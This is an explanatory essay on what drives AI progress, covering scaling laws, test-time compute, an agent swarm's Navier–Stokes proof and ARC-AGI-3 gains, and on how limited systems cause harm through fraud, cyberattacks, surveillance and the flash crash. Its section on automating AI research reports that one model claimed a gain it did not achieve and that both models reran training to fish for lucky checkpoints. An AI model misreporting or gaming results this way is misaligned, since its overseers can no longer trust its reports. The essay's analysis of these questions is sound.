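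The most important part of the reply is Epoch AI's point that reinforcement learning has made possible some tasks that a model couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute. In the formula for repeated attempts, such training raises p from zero, which no increase in k can do. Many of the new tasks also take many steps, so a model that writes more while doing them isn't necessarily making up for weak reasoning.

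### When more reasoning stops helping

Longer reasoning on a single question can eventually stop helping. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 AIME problems. They varied the reasoning length from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model began to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the limit, they made it answer.

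DeepSeek's model solved 28% of the problems with 500 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. Its score peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000. On a separate set of problems graded by difficulty, the easiest needed only about 1,000 tokens, while the hardest benefited from about 7,500.

The score clearly levels off, but it is unclear whether it then declines, because a drop of 0.9 percentage points on 60 problems is less than one problem. There is somewhat better evidence of a decline from a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, where the same model's score fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

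Zhou and colleagues also tracked individual answers, and report that beyond about 7,000 tokens DeepSeek's model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In one case it had the right answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens, then decided it might have overcounted and changed the answer to 198. The example is plausible, but the totals don't fit the scores. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens they count 18 more right answers lost than gained, which should have sharply lowered the score on 60 problems, yet the score rose by a point.

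Both models are also small by current standards. Their results show that more time can stop helping a particular model, but they don't set a general limit on reasoning. The next case used far more than 16,000 tokens.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The strongest evidence that more compute can produce better answers came in September 2026, when OpenAI's system settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

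About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (2026). Each agent was a running copy of a language model that could use tools, such as a program for running code, and exchange messages with other copies. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that some groups of agents looked for a proof that flows always stay smooth, and others for a proof that flows can break down. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful ideas and pass them on.

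Once the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The project therefore had a reliable way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is the most important requirement for making repeated attempts useful.

Compute clearly played a large part. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about a century for a single agent. An agent running eight times as fast would still need more than twelve years. Together the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is around 13 million per agent, some 800 times the longest reasoning that Zhou and colleagues tested.

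Few mathematicians could have paid for it. OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, Live Science reported. The software developer Simon Willison got the same figure by multiplying 300 billion tokens, the total for every problem OpenAI tried, by the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million.

But the agents built on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the strategy of using a smooth outside force to make a flow break down. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Antieau expresses awe at the result but says the AI was "following in the footsteps" of people who had worked on this class of problems for many years.

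Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already made substantial progress with the same approach and much less computing, solving three closely related problems. Buckmaster said that a mathematician and a language model could now do all that work in a month, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing a rumor that turned out to be about the pair. It denies that its staff or agents saw their work before its release, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The rumor itself may also have helped, because it suggested that the problem could now be solved.

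The model's skill also mattered. OpenAI used a new internal model that it called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It had been training the model only since August 28, and it launched the project on September 1 partly because the model's test results had jumped, even though chips had not become faster that week. When further training produced a better version during the project, OpenAI switched the agents to it. This continued improvement counts against Ord's worry that companies might be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence, although OpenAI didn't explain how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

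A smaller result from the same project shows how much a skilled model can do with less agent time. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a flow. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that these flows can also break down, in this case with no outside force. That took at most 5,000 agent-hours, less than a hundredth of the Navier–Stokes effort. After seeing this proof, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result to build on.

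Several commentators compared the result with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. Both used an enormous amount of computing for their time. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and judged each by fairly simple rules, whereas the 10,000 agents together wrote only about 400,000 tokens a second, each from a model that had already learned a great deal of mathematics.

Two experiments could separate skill from compute, but OpenAI reported neither. One would give an older model the same 130 billion tokens, and the other would give the new model a thousandth as many. If the older model failed and the new one still succeeded, training would explain most of the new model's success.

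## Spending speed on training: compute, methods and data

A language model begins training with random internal numbers, so its guesses about text are no better than chance. The training program gives it a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough of these corrections, the model has picked up spelling, grammar, facts and some reasoning, because all of them help to predict text.

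Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of internal numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. A developer with faster chips, or more of them, can therefore train a larger model or use more text in the same time.

### How compute reduces error

Developers track training with a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that gave it one chance in 100 has a loss of 4.6, and a model that was certain of it has a loss of zero. The average loss over a large body of text falls as compute grows, and a scaling law is a formula for that fall:

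loss = floor + A / C^a

C is the training compute. The floor is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses. Some error always remains because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody can know for certain which word follows "For lunch she had". Researchers find A and a by training models of several sizes and fitting a curve to their losses.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used a floor of 1.9 and found that A was 86.2 and a was 0.093 for a modern design trained on web text. For a training run of 10^16 operations, which an H100 chip could do in about ten seconds at its peak speed, the formula gives a loss of 1.9 + 2.80, or 4.70. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 1.9 + 2.26, or 4.16, and raises the model's typical probability for the right token from about 1 in 110 to 1 in 64. Another tenfold increase raises it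 to about 1 in 42.

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about 19% of the error above the floor, so halving that error takes about 1,700 times the compute. If chips keep giving 49% more performance per dollar each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer with a fixed budget would wait almost 19 years to be able to buy that much compute. Leading developers have increased their training compute fivefold a year, and at that rate they would need less than five years.

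The exponent varies with the text and the method. Gundlach and colleagues cite another experiment that found an exponent of 0.154, which means that halving the error above the floor takes only about 90 times the compute. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord takes an exponent of about 0.05 from the best-known scaling graphs. At that value, halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, or a millionfold increase. Ord concludes that such progress can't go on forever, because it depends on inputs that grow exponentially.

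### What the formula leaves out

A scaling law predicts a model's average error, which can hide a new ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the probability a model assigns to the correct answers rises from 1% to 100%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0005, too little to notice on the curve. So a developer can forecast a planned model's loss quite well without knowing what the model will be able to do.

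Tests of particular abilities have the opposite fault, since they often show no progress and then a great deal. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

where s depends on the benchmark. This is an S-shaped curve. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores near zero, and so does a somewhat better one. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. Once capability gets close to the difficulty, the score climbs quickly, so steady improvement can look like a sudden leap.

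### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

A scaling law describes one training method. With a better method, developers can reach the same loss using less compute, an improvement called algorithmic progress. In 2024, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others estimated from hundreds of past language models that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Moore's law gives a factor of only 32 in ten years, so methods seemed to have improved far more than chips.

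Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They took a small modern model, swapped its newer components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding other researchers' estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

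They then trained models of several sizes and found that the gains from most of the changes did not grow with scale. The exception was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and must compress everything it has read into a summary of fixed size. A Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, can refer back to each earlier token directly.

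The fitted exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Under the two fitted formulas, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies this ratio by about 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, the move to early Transformers accounted for a factor of 352. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by better balancing model size and the amount of training text. An influential 2020 paper had led them to spend too much of their extra compute on bigger models and too little on more text, but a 2022 paper showed that the two should grow together. The smaller improvements contributed a factor of 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360, which is within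 a factor of seven of the original 22,000.

The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million internal numbers, while the estimate for 2023 applies to training runs with tens of thousands of times as much compute. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. But Transformers' advantage clearly grew within the range Gundlach and colleagues tested, and that matters more for the speed argument than the exact total.

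### Why hardware and ideas have no fixed shares

Doublings from hardware and from methods can be counted separately only if a better method saves the same factor of compute on any hardware. The chess program's gains were counted this way, with three doublings from hardware and five from programming. But the value of a training method can depend on the hardware. For someone with only 10^16 operations to spend, methods may have improved about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law, while the same published ideas gave a large laboratory a gain in the thousands.

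The switch from LSTMs to Transformers also made each new chip more valuable. A tenfold increase in compute removes about 14% of an LSTM's error above the floor and about 19% of a Transformer's. There is no single way to divide the progress between hardware and ideas, because each raised the value of the other.

Even the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that use mixture of experts, a technique in which only part of the model works on each token. The series seems to gain about 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays twofold, with no yearly gain.

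Researchers may also need a lot of compute to find such ideas, because a method that helps mainly at large scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment.

### The contribution of better text

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of methods and data by training every combination of seven model designs and seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. At 10^19 operations, better text was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and better designs to a 3.7-fold increase.

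The low figure for designs fits the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, because the oldest design that Patel and Han tested was already a Transformer. Better text may also help large models less, because they have room to store both useful and useless material. Patel and Han add that many design changes did little for efficiency but kept very large training runs from failing. Such changes let developers use chips that would otherwise not have helped them.

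### Yearly rates

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. They first measured how capability rises with compute by comparing models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in a family share a training recipe but differ in compute. They then credited the improvement among leading models that compute didn't explain to better methods and data. The estimates ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50, mainly because those based on the newest Llama family were much higher than those based on the older two.

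On their scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods and data would have added about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. A fivefold yearly increase in compute would add about 0.27, so the two roughly account for the total. But only part of the growth in compute comes from better chips. A 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar would add 0.07 units, or about an eighth of the total.

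That eighth is a rough guide at best. It assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this, and the comparison with LSTMs makes it doubtful. Companies may also buy more chips because the chips are better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten. Agreement between published rates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that the compute needed halves every six to eight months, and argues that two of them concern training a model and the third concerns running one.

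In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) measure the pace of AI progress by how long programming tasks take a person. In about a year, AI agents went from reliably completing some tasks of under 10 minutes to some of about half an hour. The researchers found that extra compute in initial training still improved models, but that a growing part of the improvement came from techniques developers apply afterward. They thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same rate or speed up dramatically.

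### The bitter lesson

Chips can contribute a small share each year and still play a large role over decades. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued for such a role in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. In his account, this helps for a while, but then progress stalls, and a more general method that can use more computation overtakes these programs. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods of this kind, and his examples included chess, Go and speech recognition.

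In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network called AlexNet on two consumer graphics cards in about six days, and it won that year's leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers had been building networks of the same general type since the 1980s, but they had lacked both chips fast enough to train a large one and a collection of more than a million labeled photographs to train it on.

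Methods then improved faster than chips. According to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Moore's law would have given a factor of about 11 over the same period.

Sutton's argument is persuasive about which kinds of method win in the long run. It is less useful for choosing among those methods, since an LSTM is also a general learning method and researchers still had to invent the Transformer. It also depends on compute continuing to get cheaper and scaling continuing to improve results. Sutskever now expects ideas to matter more again. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026. Ord similarly expects scaling to contribute about half as much to AI progress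 as it has since 2020, though he accepts that somebody may find a new way to scale.

### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, rose much too fast that year for better chips to explain. The test consists of small game-like environments whose rules and goals aren't stated, though most people work them out fairly quickly. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on how many actions a player takes to complete each level, compared with a human baseline. Time doesn't count, so the same model taking the same actions on a faster chip would get the same score.

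| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best available models | Under 1% | – |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

At the trend rate, Nvidia's chips would have become about 38% faster in those eight months. If OpenAI's training compute followed the industry's trend, it roughly tripled. Scores rose by far more than either. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% only three months before GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

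The setup, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it remembers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of cutting it off, the model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts such settings if all customers can use them, they weren't designed for the benchmark, and the developer reports them and their cost.

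The model itself probably contributed a great deal to GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%, since GPT-5.6 Sol also had an adapted setup and scored 38.3%. Constantin (2026) is therefore only partly right to credit the setup in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-6.2 Astra also needed an adapted setup to reach the 100% that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Faster chips alone would have supplied little of even a moderate gain in ability in eight months, though a defender of hardware can still make two points. First, these runs used a lot of test-time compute, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the 62.7% result at $26,000. Second, benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, so a rise from under 1% to 70% doesn't mean that the models became 70 times more intelligent. A moderate gain in ability could have raised scores that much on the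 steep part of the curve.

### Machines that improve chips and methods

The speed argument would be stronger if smarter machines designed faster chips, which then trained smarter machines. The first half of that loop has begun. Since early 2025, OpenAI has used its models to help design Jalapeño, its first custom chip for inference. Its engineers estimate that the models' changes cut the circuit area of two main parts of the chip by about 13% and 10%. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two.

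OpenAI also worked with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips. Its model improved AMD's flagship graphics design by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI says this was about a year's progress in less than five months, and AMD has already included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing. The model could test each change using Synopsys chip-design software, which checked that the rewritten circuit still behaved correctly and measured whether it was better.

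These gains improve on designs that experts had already optimized, but they are small compared with what training needs. If a 14% improvement turned entirely into extra training compute, the error above the floor would fall by 1.2% under the scaling law above. A better design also has to be manufactured before anyone can train a model on it.

Improving methods could be much quicker, since a new training program needs no factory. But models have been less successful at inventing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each had to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

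GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," where checkpoints are saved versions of the model, some of which score well by chance.

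Newer models did better but still didn't fully match the human method, which they had probably seen during training. The experiment covers only one invention, so it can't show how models would do across AI research. Its result does fit the contrast with chip design, where the models started from a working circuit and could reliably check each change. Models may also be well suited to choosing better training text. Patel and Han report the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could try many collections of text and keep whichever works best.

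### Whether the loop could run away

Some writers expect such a loop to cause an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) gives five reasons to doubt this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that they will then keep improving at an accelerating rate until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered.

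Two of his other reasons are general limits on growth. A single step that is hard to improve can slow the whole process, as in Amdahl's law, and growth eventually reaches physical limits such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy.

Thorstad's most relevant reason is that growth in hardware has not brought proportional growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He points to chess, Go and weather forecasting, where exponential growth in compute brought only steady gains, and asks his opponents to name a measure of intelligence on which the gains were exponential.

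One candidate now is the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely track this length, which doubles every four or five months on their figures. Their formulas, combined, imply that a model trained with ten times the compute can do tasks about four times as long. That is less than proportional, as Thorstad maintains, but much better than adding a fixed amount for each tenfold increase. He could reply that a machine able to do a task four times as long isn't necessarily four times as intelligent.

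His remaining reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and for less than one in the 2000s. The research effort needed to keep chips improving at the pace of Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

The 18-fold rise was spread over about 21 doublings of computing power, at one every two years, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If automated researchers did the work, the doublings would speed up if each one made them more than 14% more productive, and slow down if the gain were smaller. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much machines' research ability improves with extra compute, and no one has measured that for machines that do the whole job.

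The calculation also treats the supply of research as the only bottleneck. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether shortages of training data could stop such a process from accelerating. The author expects shortages to slow the process but was not convinced that any would stop it from accelerating. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* raises other bottlenecks, including limits on compute and the need for data from real-world experiments.

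Gundlach and colleagues' results give Thorstad some further support. The largest improvement in methods they found was worth a factor of about eight in small training runs and hundreds in large ones. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could still find better methods, but they would miss the part of the gain that comes only with more compute. To get it, they would have to wait for people to build more chips, power stations and data centers.

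## How a limited system can do harm on a large scale

A machine can be dangerous without matching people at nearly all mental tasks, contrary to the threshold argument. A password-guessing program, for example, only tries common passwords on one account after another. It can be wrong thousands of times for every time it is right and still do damage, because each guess takes almost no computing power, it can make millions of them, and a login page opens the account to anyone who enters the right password.

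A limited system can do serious harm if it does one task well enough, cheaply enough and often enough, and if people or other machines act on its output. This can happen in four ways: people misuse the system deliberately, people trust its mistakes, an organization uses it to watch a whole population, or fast automatic systems react to one another before anyone has time to step in.

### The Asilomar panel

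In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. After months of discussion by email and phone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported that members were skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent machines on a large scale. The group that discussed these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on nearer-term problems. One was that criminals or hostile governments might use AI "for malevolent purposes." The chairs knew of no such case yet, but they could imagine computer viruses that learned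 about the people and organizations they attacked.

The best-known example from the meeting comes from The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), which says the researchers asked what a criminal could do with a speech synthesizer that passed as human. Horvitz and Selman's report discusses machines that fake feelings, but as an ethical and psychological problem rather than a criminal one.

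The panel's doubts about superintelligence carry less weight now because they date from a time when, as Horvitz and Selman noted, AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. The worry about crime has held up better because it didn't depend on how intelligent machines would become. Criminals now use imitated voices in fraud, where a voice has to fool only one listener for a few minutes.

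### When a cheap attempt pays

For a criminal who cares only about money, an attempt is worth making when

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Here the cost includes the criminal's time and the risk of punishment. Suppose that a phone fraud works on one person in 2,000 and brings in $2,000 when it does. The average gain is then $1 per call. If a human caller costs $2 per call, the fraud loses money. If a program makes the same call for five cents and is exactly as persuasive, the fraud pays. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on cost:

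| A million calls | Human callers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Victims | 500 | 500 |
| Money taken | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Result for the criminal | $1,000,000 loss | $950,000 profit |

The program could be one-twentieth as persuasive as the human callers and still break even. It can also profit from poorer victims. At one success in 2,000 calls, human callers need to take more than $4,000 from each victim to profit, while the program needs only a little over $100.

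Faster chips can make machines more dangerous without making them more intelligent. A chip that does twice as much work for the same money halves the computing cost of each attempt to cause harm, even if the program stays the same.

The example assumes that the chance of success stays fixed. In practice, people who get a fraudulent call every day learn to hang up, and the criminal still has to get the money out of a bank. Defenders can also change each part of the formula. A bank can lower the chance of success by holding large transfers for a day, and lower the gain by limiting the size of transfers.

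Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, makes a similar argument about hacking in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left everyone else to crude automatic scans. AI agents are cheap enough to use on an ordinary company's forgotten web addresses and old code, so obscurity no longer protects such a company.

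### AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Many of the attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets a language model carry out an attack step by step. Security staff originally used such tools to test their own defenses.

The NCSC said the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, using tools that gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, cost little and didn't get tired. Standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The tools are also noisy, which makes them fairly easy to detect.

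Detection helps only if somebody can respond in time. These tools can enter a network and steal its data within minutes. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds, while the decision to shut down an important system can take an hour. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to many such incidents at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Help Net Security.

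Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received fewer than 200 reports of data breaches a month from April through June 2026, or under seven a day. In the first 16 days of October it received 830, about 52 a day. *Double Trouble*, an article on the news site Nippon.com, adds that four of the October breaches each affected more than 10 million people.

The Japanese figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused. *Double Trouble* links many of the breaches to AI only tentatively. The number of reports may also overstate the number of separate attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies. But a different count also rose. MM Research Institute recorded 193 incidents in October, 138% more than in September, according to TRT Haber's Turkish summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

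The cyberattacks are an imperfect test of the threshold argument because the frameworks aren't narrow systems. They run on general-purpose language models, which can also write an essay or plan a trip. The NCSC's findings still count against the argument, since the NCSC attributes the rise mainly to speed and cost, and most of the attacks needed no more skill than ordinary human attackers have.

In its annual report, the NCSC expected attackers to use AI more to scale up existing techniques than to find new flaws. That may be changing. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that governments and companies had just spent a week on urgent security updates, after researchers used AI to help find two critical flaws in a programming language that most websites rely on.

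Stronger evidence came on December 1, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the newer models were more skilled at this task as well as cheap to use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If such a run succeeded against only one real company in a hundred, an attacker would still cover the computing costs whenever a break-in was worth more than $16,800.

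Real companies would often be harder to attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up but warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

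### Errors that people trust

A system can also do harm that nobody intends. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on an accounting system called Horizon. The software had faults that made money appear to be missing from the branches. Horizon did little more than add up transactions, but prosecutors and courts treated its totals as reliable evidence.

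A more accurate system can do more harm than a less accurate one if it leads people to stop checking its decisions. Suppose a program gets 10% of a million decisions wrong, and staff who check every decision catch nine in ten of the errors, so 10,000 get through. If a better version gets only 2% wrong but the staff stop checking, 20,000 errors get through, twice as many as before.

One group on the Asilomar panel considered systems that might someday make, or advise on, decisions about medical treatment or weapons targeting. It asked who would be liable if such a system behaved in a harmful way that nobody had foreseen.

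### Monitoring whole populations

Watching people used to take a lot of labor. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of around 16 million, but could follow only some people closely. If a clerk needs five minutes to review the places one person visited in a day, checking 10 million people every day would take more than 100,000 clerks working eight-hour shifts. A program can do the same job by matching phone locations against a list of addresses, without understanding why anyone went there. Speech recognition similarly reduces the labor needed to monitor phone calls.

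Such a program can be quite inaccurate and still be useful to a government. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million people belong to a banned group, and the program correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 members and about 100,000 other people, so more than 99% of the people flagged would not belong to the group. A court should reject evidence that weak, but a government that mainly wants to frighten people may not care. Everyone who knows about the program still has a reason to avoid the addresses on the list.

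The Asilomar researchers discussed software that could mine personal information from smartphones. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that he arrived very optimistic about AI but left wanting to speak out more, particularly about "the vast amounts of data collected about our personal lives."

### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour. At the lowest point, almost $1 trillion of market value had disappeared. Staff of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate US futures and shares, published the results of their investigation that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

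Investors were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

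High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought many of these contracts at first. Then they started selling them, often to one another. Passing the same contracts back and forth pushed up the trading volume without bringing in buyers who wanted to keep them. The fund's program set a higher sales target when volume was higher. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, its target for the next minute was 1,800, and if the traders doubled the volume by passing contracts around, the target rose to 3,600.

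In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. *The Flash Crash* quotes official findings that by 2:45:28, buyers' remaining orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the earlier level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to recover.

None of these programs had to malfunction. The high-frequency traders' programs seem to have behaved much as they had on the three previous days, and the fund's program followed its instructions. Chilton (2010), then a member of the futures commission, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit."

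The flash crash is a better test of the threshold argument than the cyberattacks, because the trading programs involved were narrow. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, argues that the danger in such cases comes from speed. People understand each program, but they can't follow thousands of them interacting at once. He expects something like speed limits for algorithms, and the five-second pause worked roughly that way.

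Most prices recovered the same day, so the lasting damage was much smaller than $1 trillion, although people who sold near the bottom lost money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control. Traders had spent years handing their work over to machines before the market fell in minutes, and no sudden leap in the machines' ability caused the crash.

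Automatic traders can also react together to false information. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Programs that read the news sold at once, and share prices briefly dropped. Language models may make such episodes worse. In a simulation described in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), adding 400 AI agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%, even though nobody had attacked or tampered with the agents.

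### Whether the danger lies in people

One objection is that these cases show only that people are dangerous, since criminals choose to commit fraud and governments choose to spy on their citizens. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, makes a related point about cyberattacks in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, blaming years of neglected systems and missing basic protections rather than AI itself.

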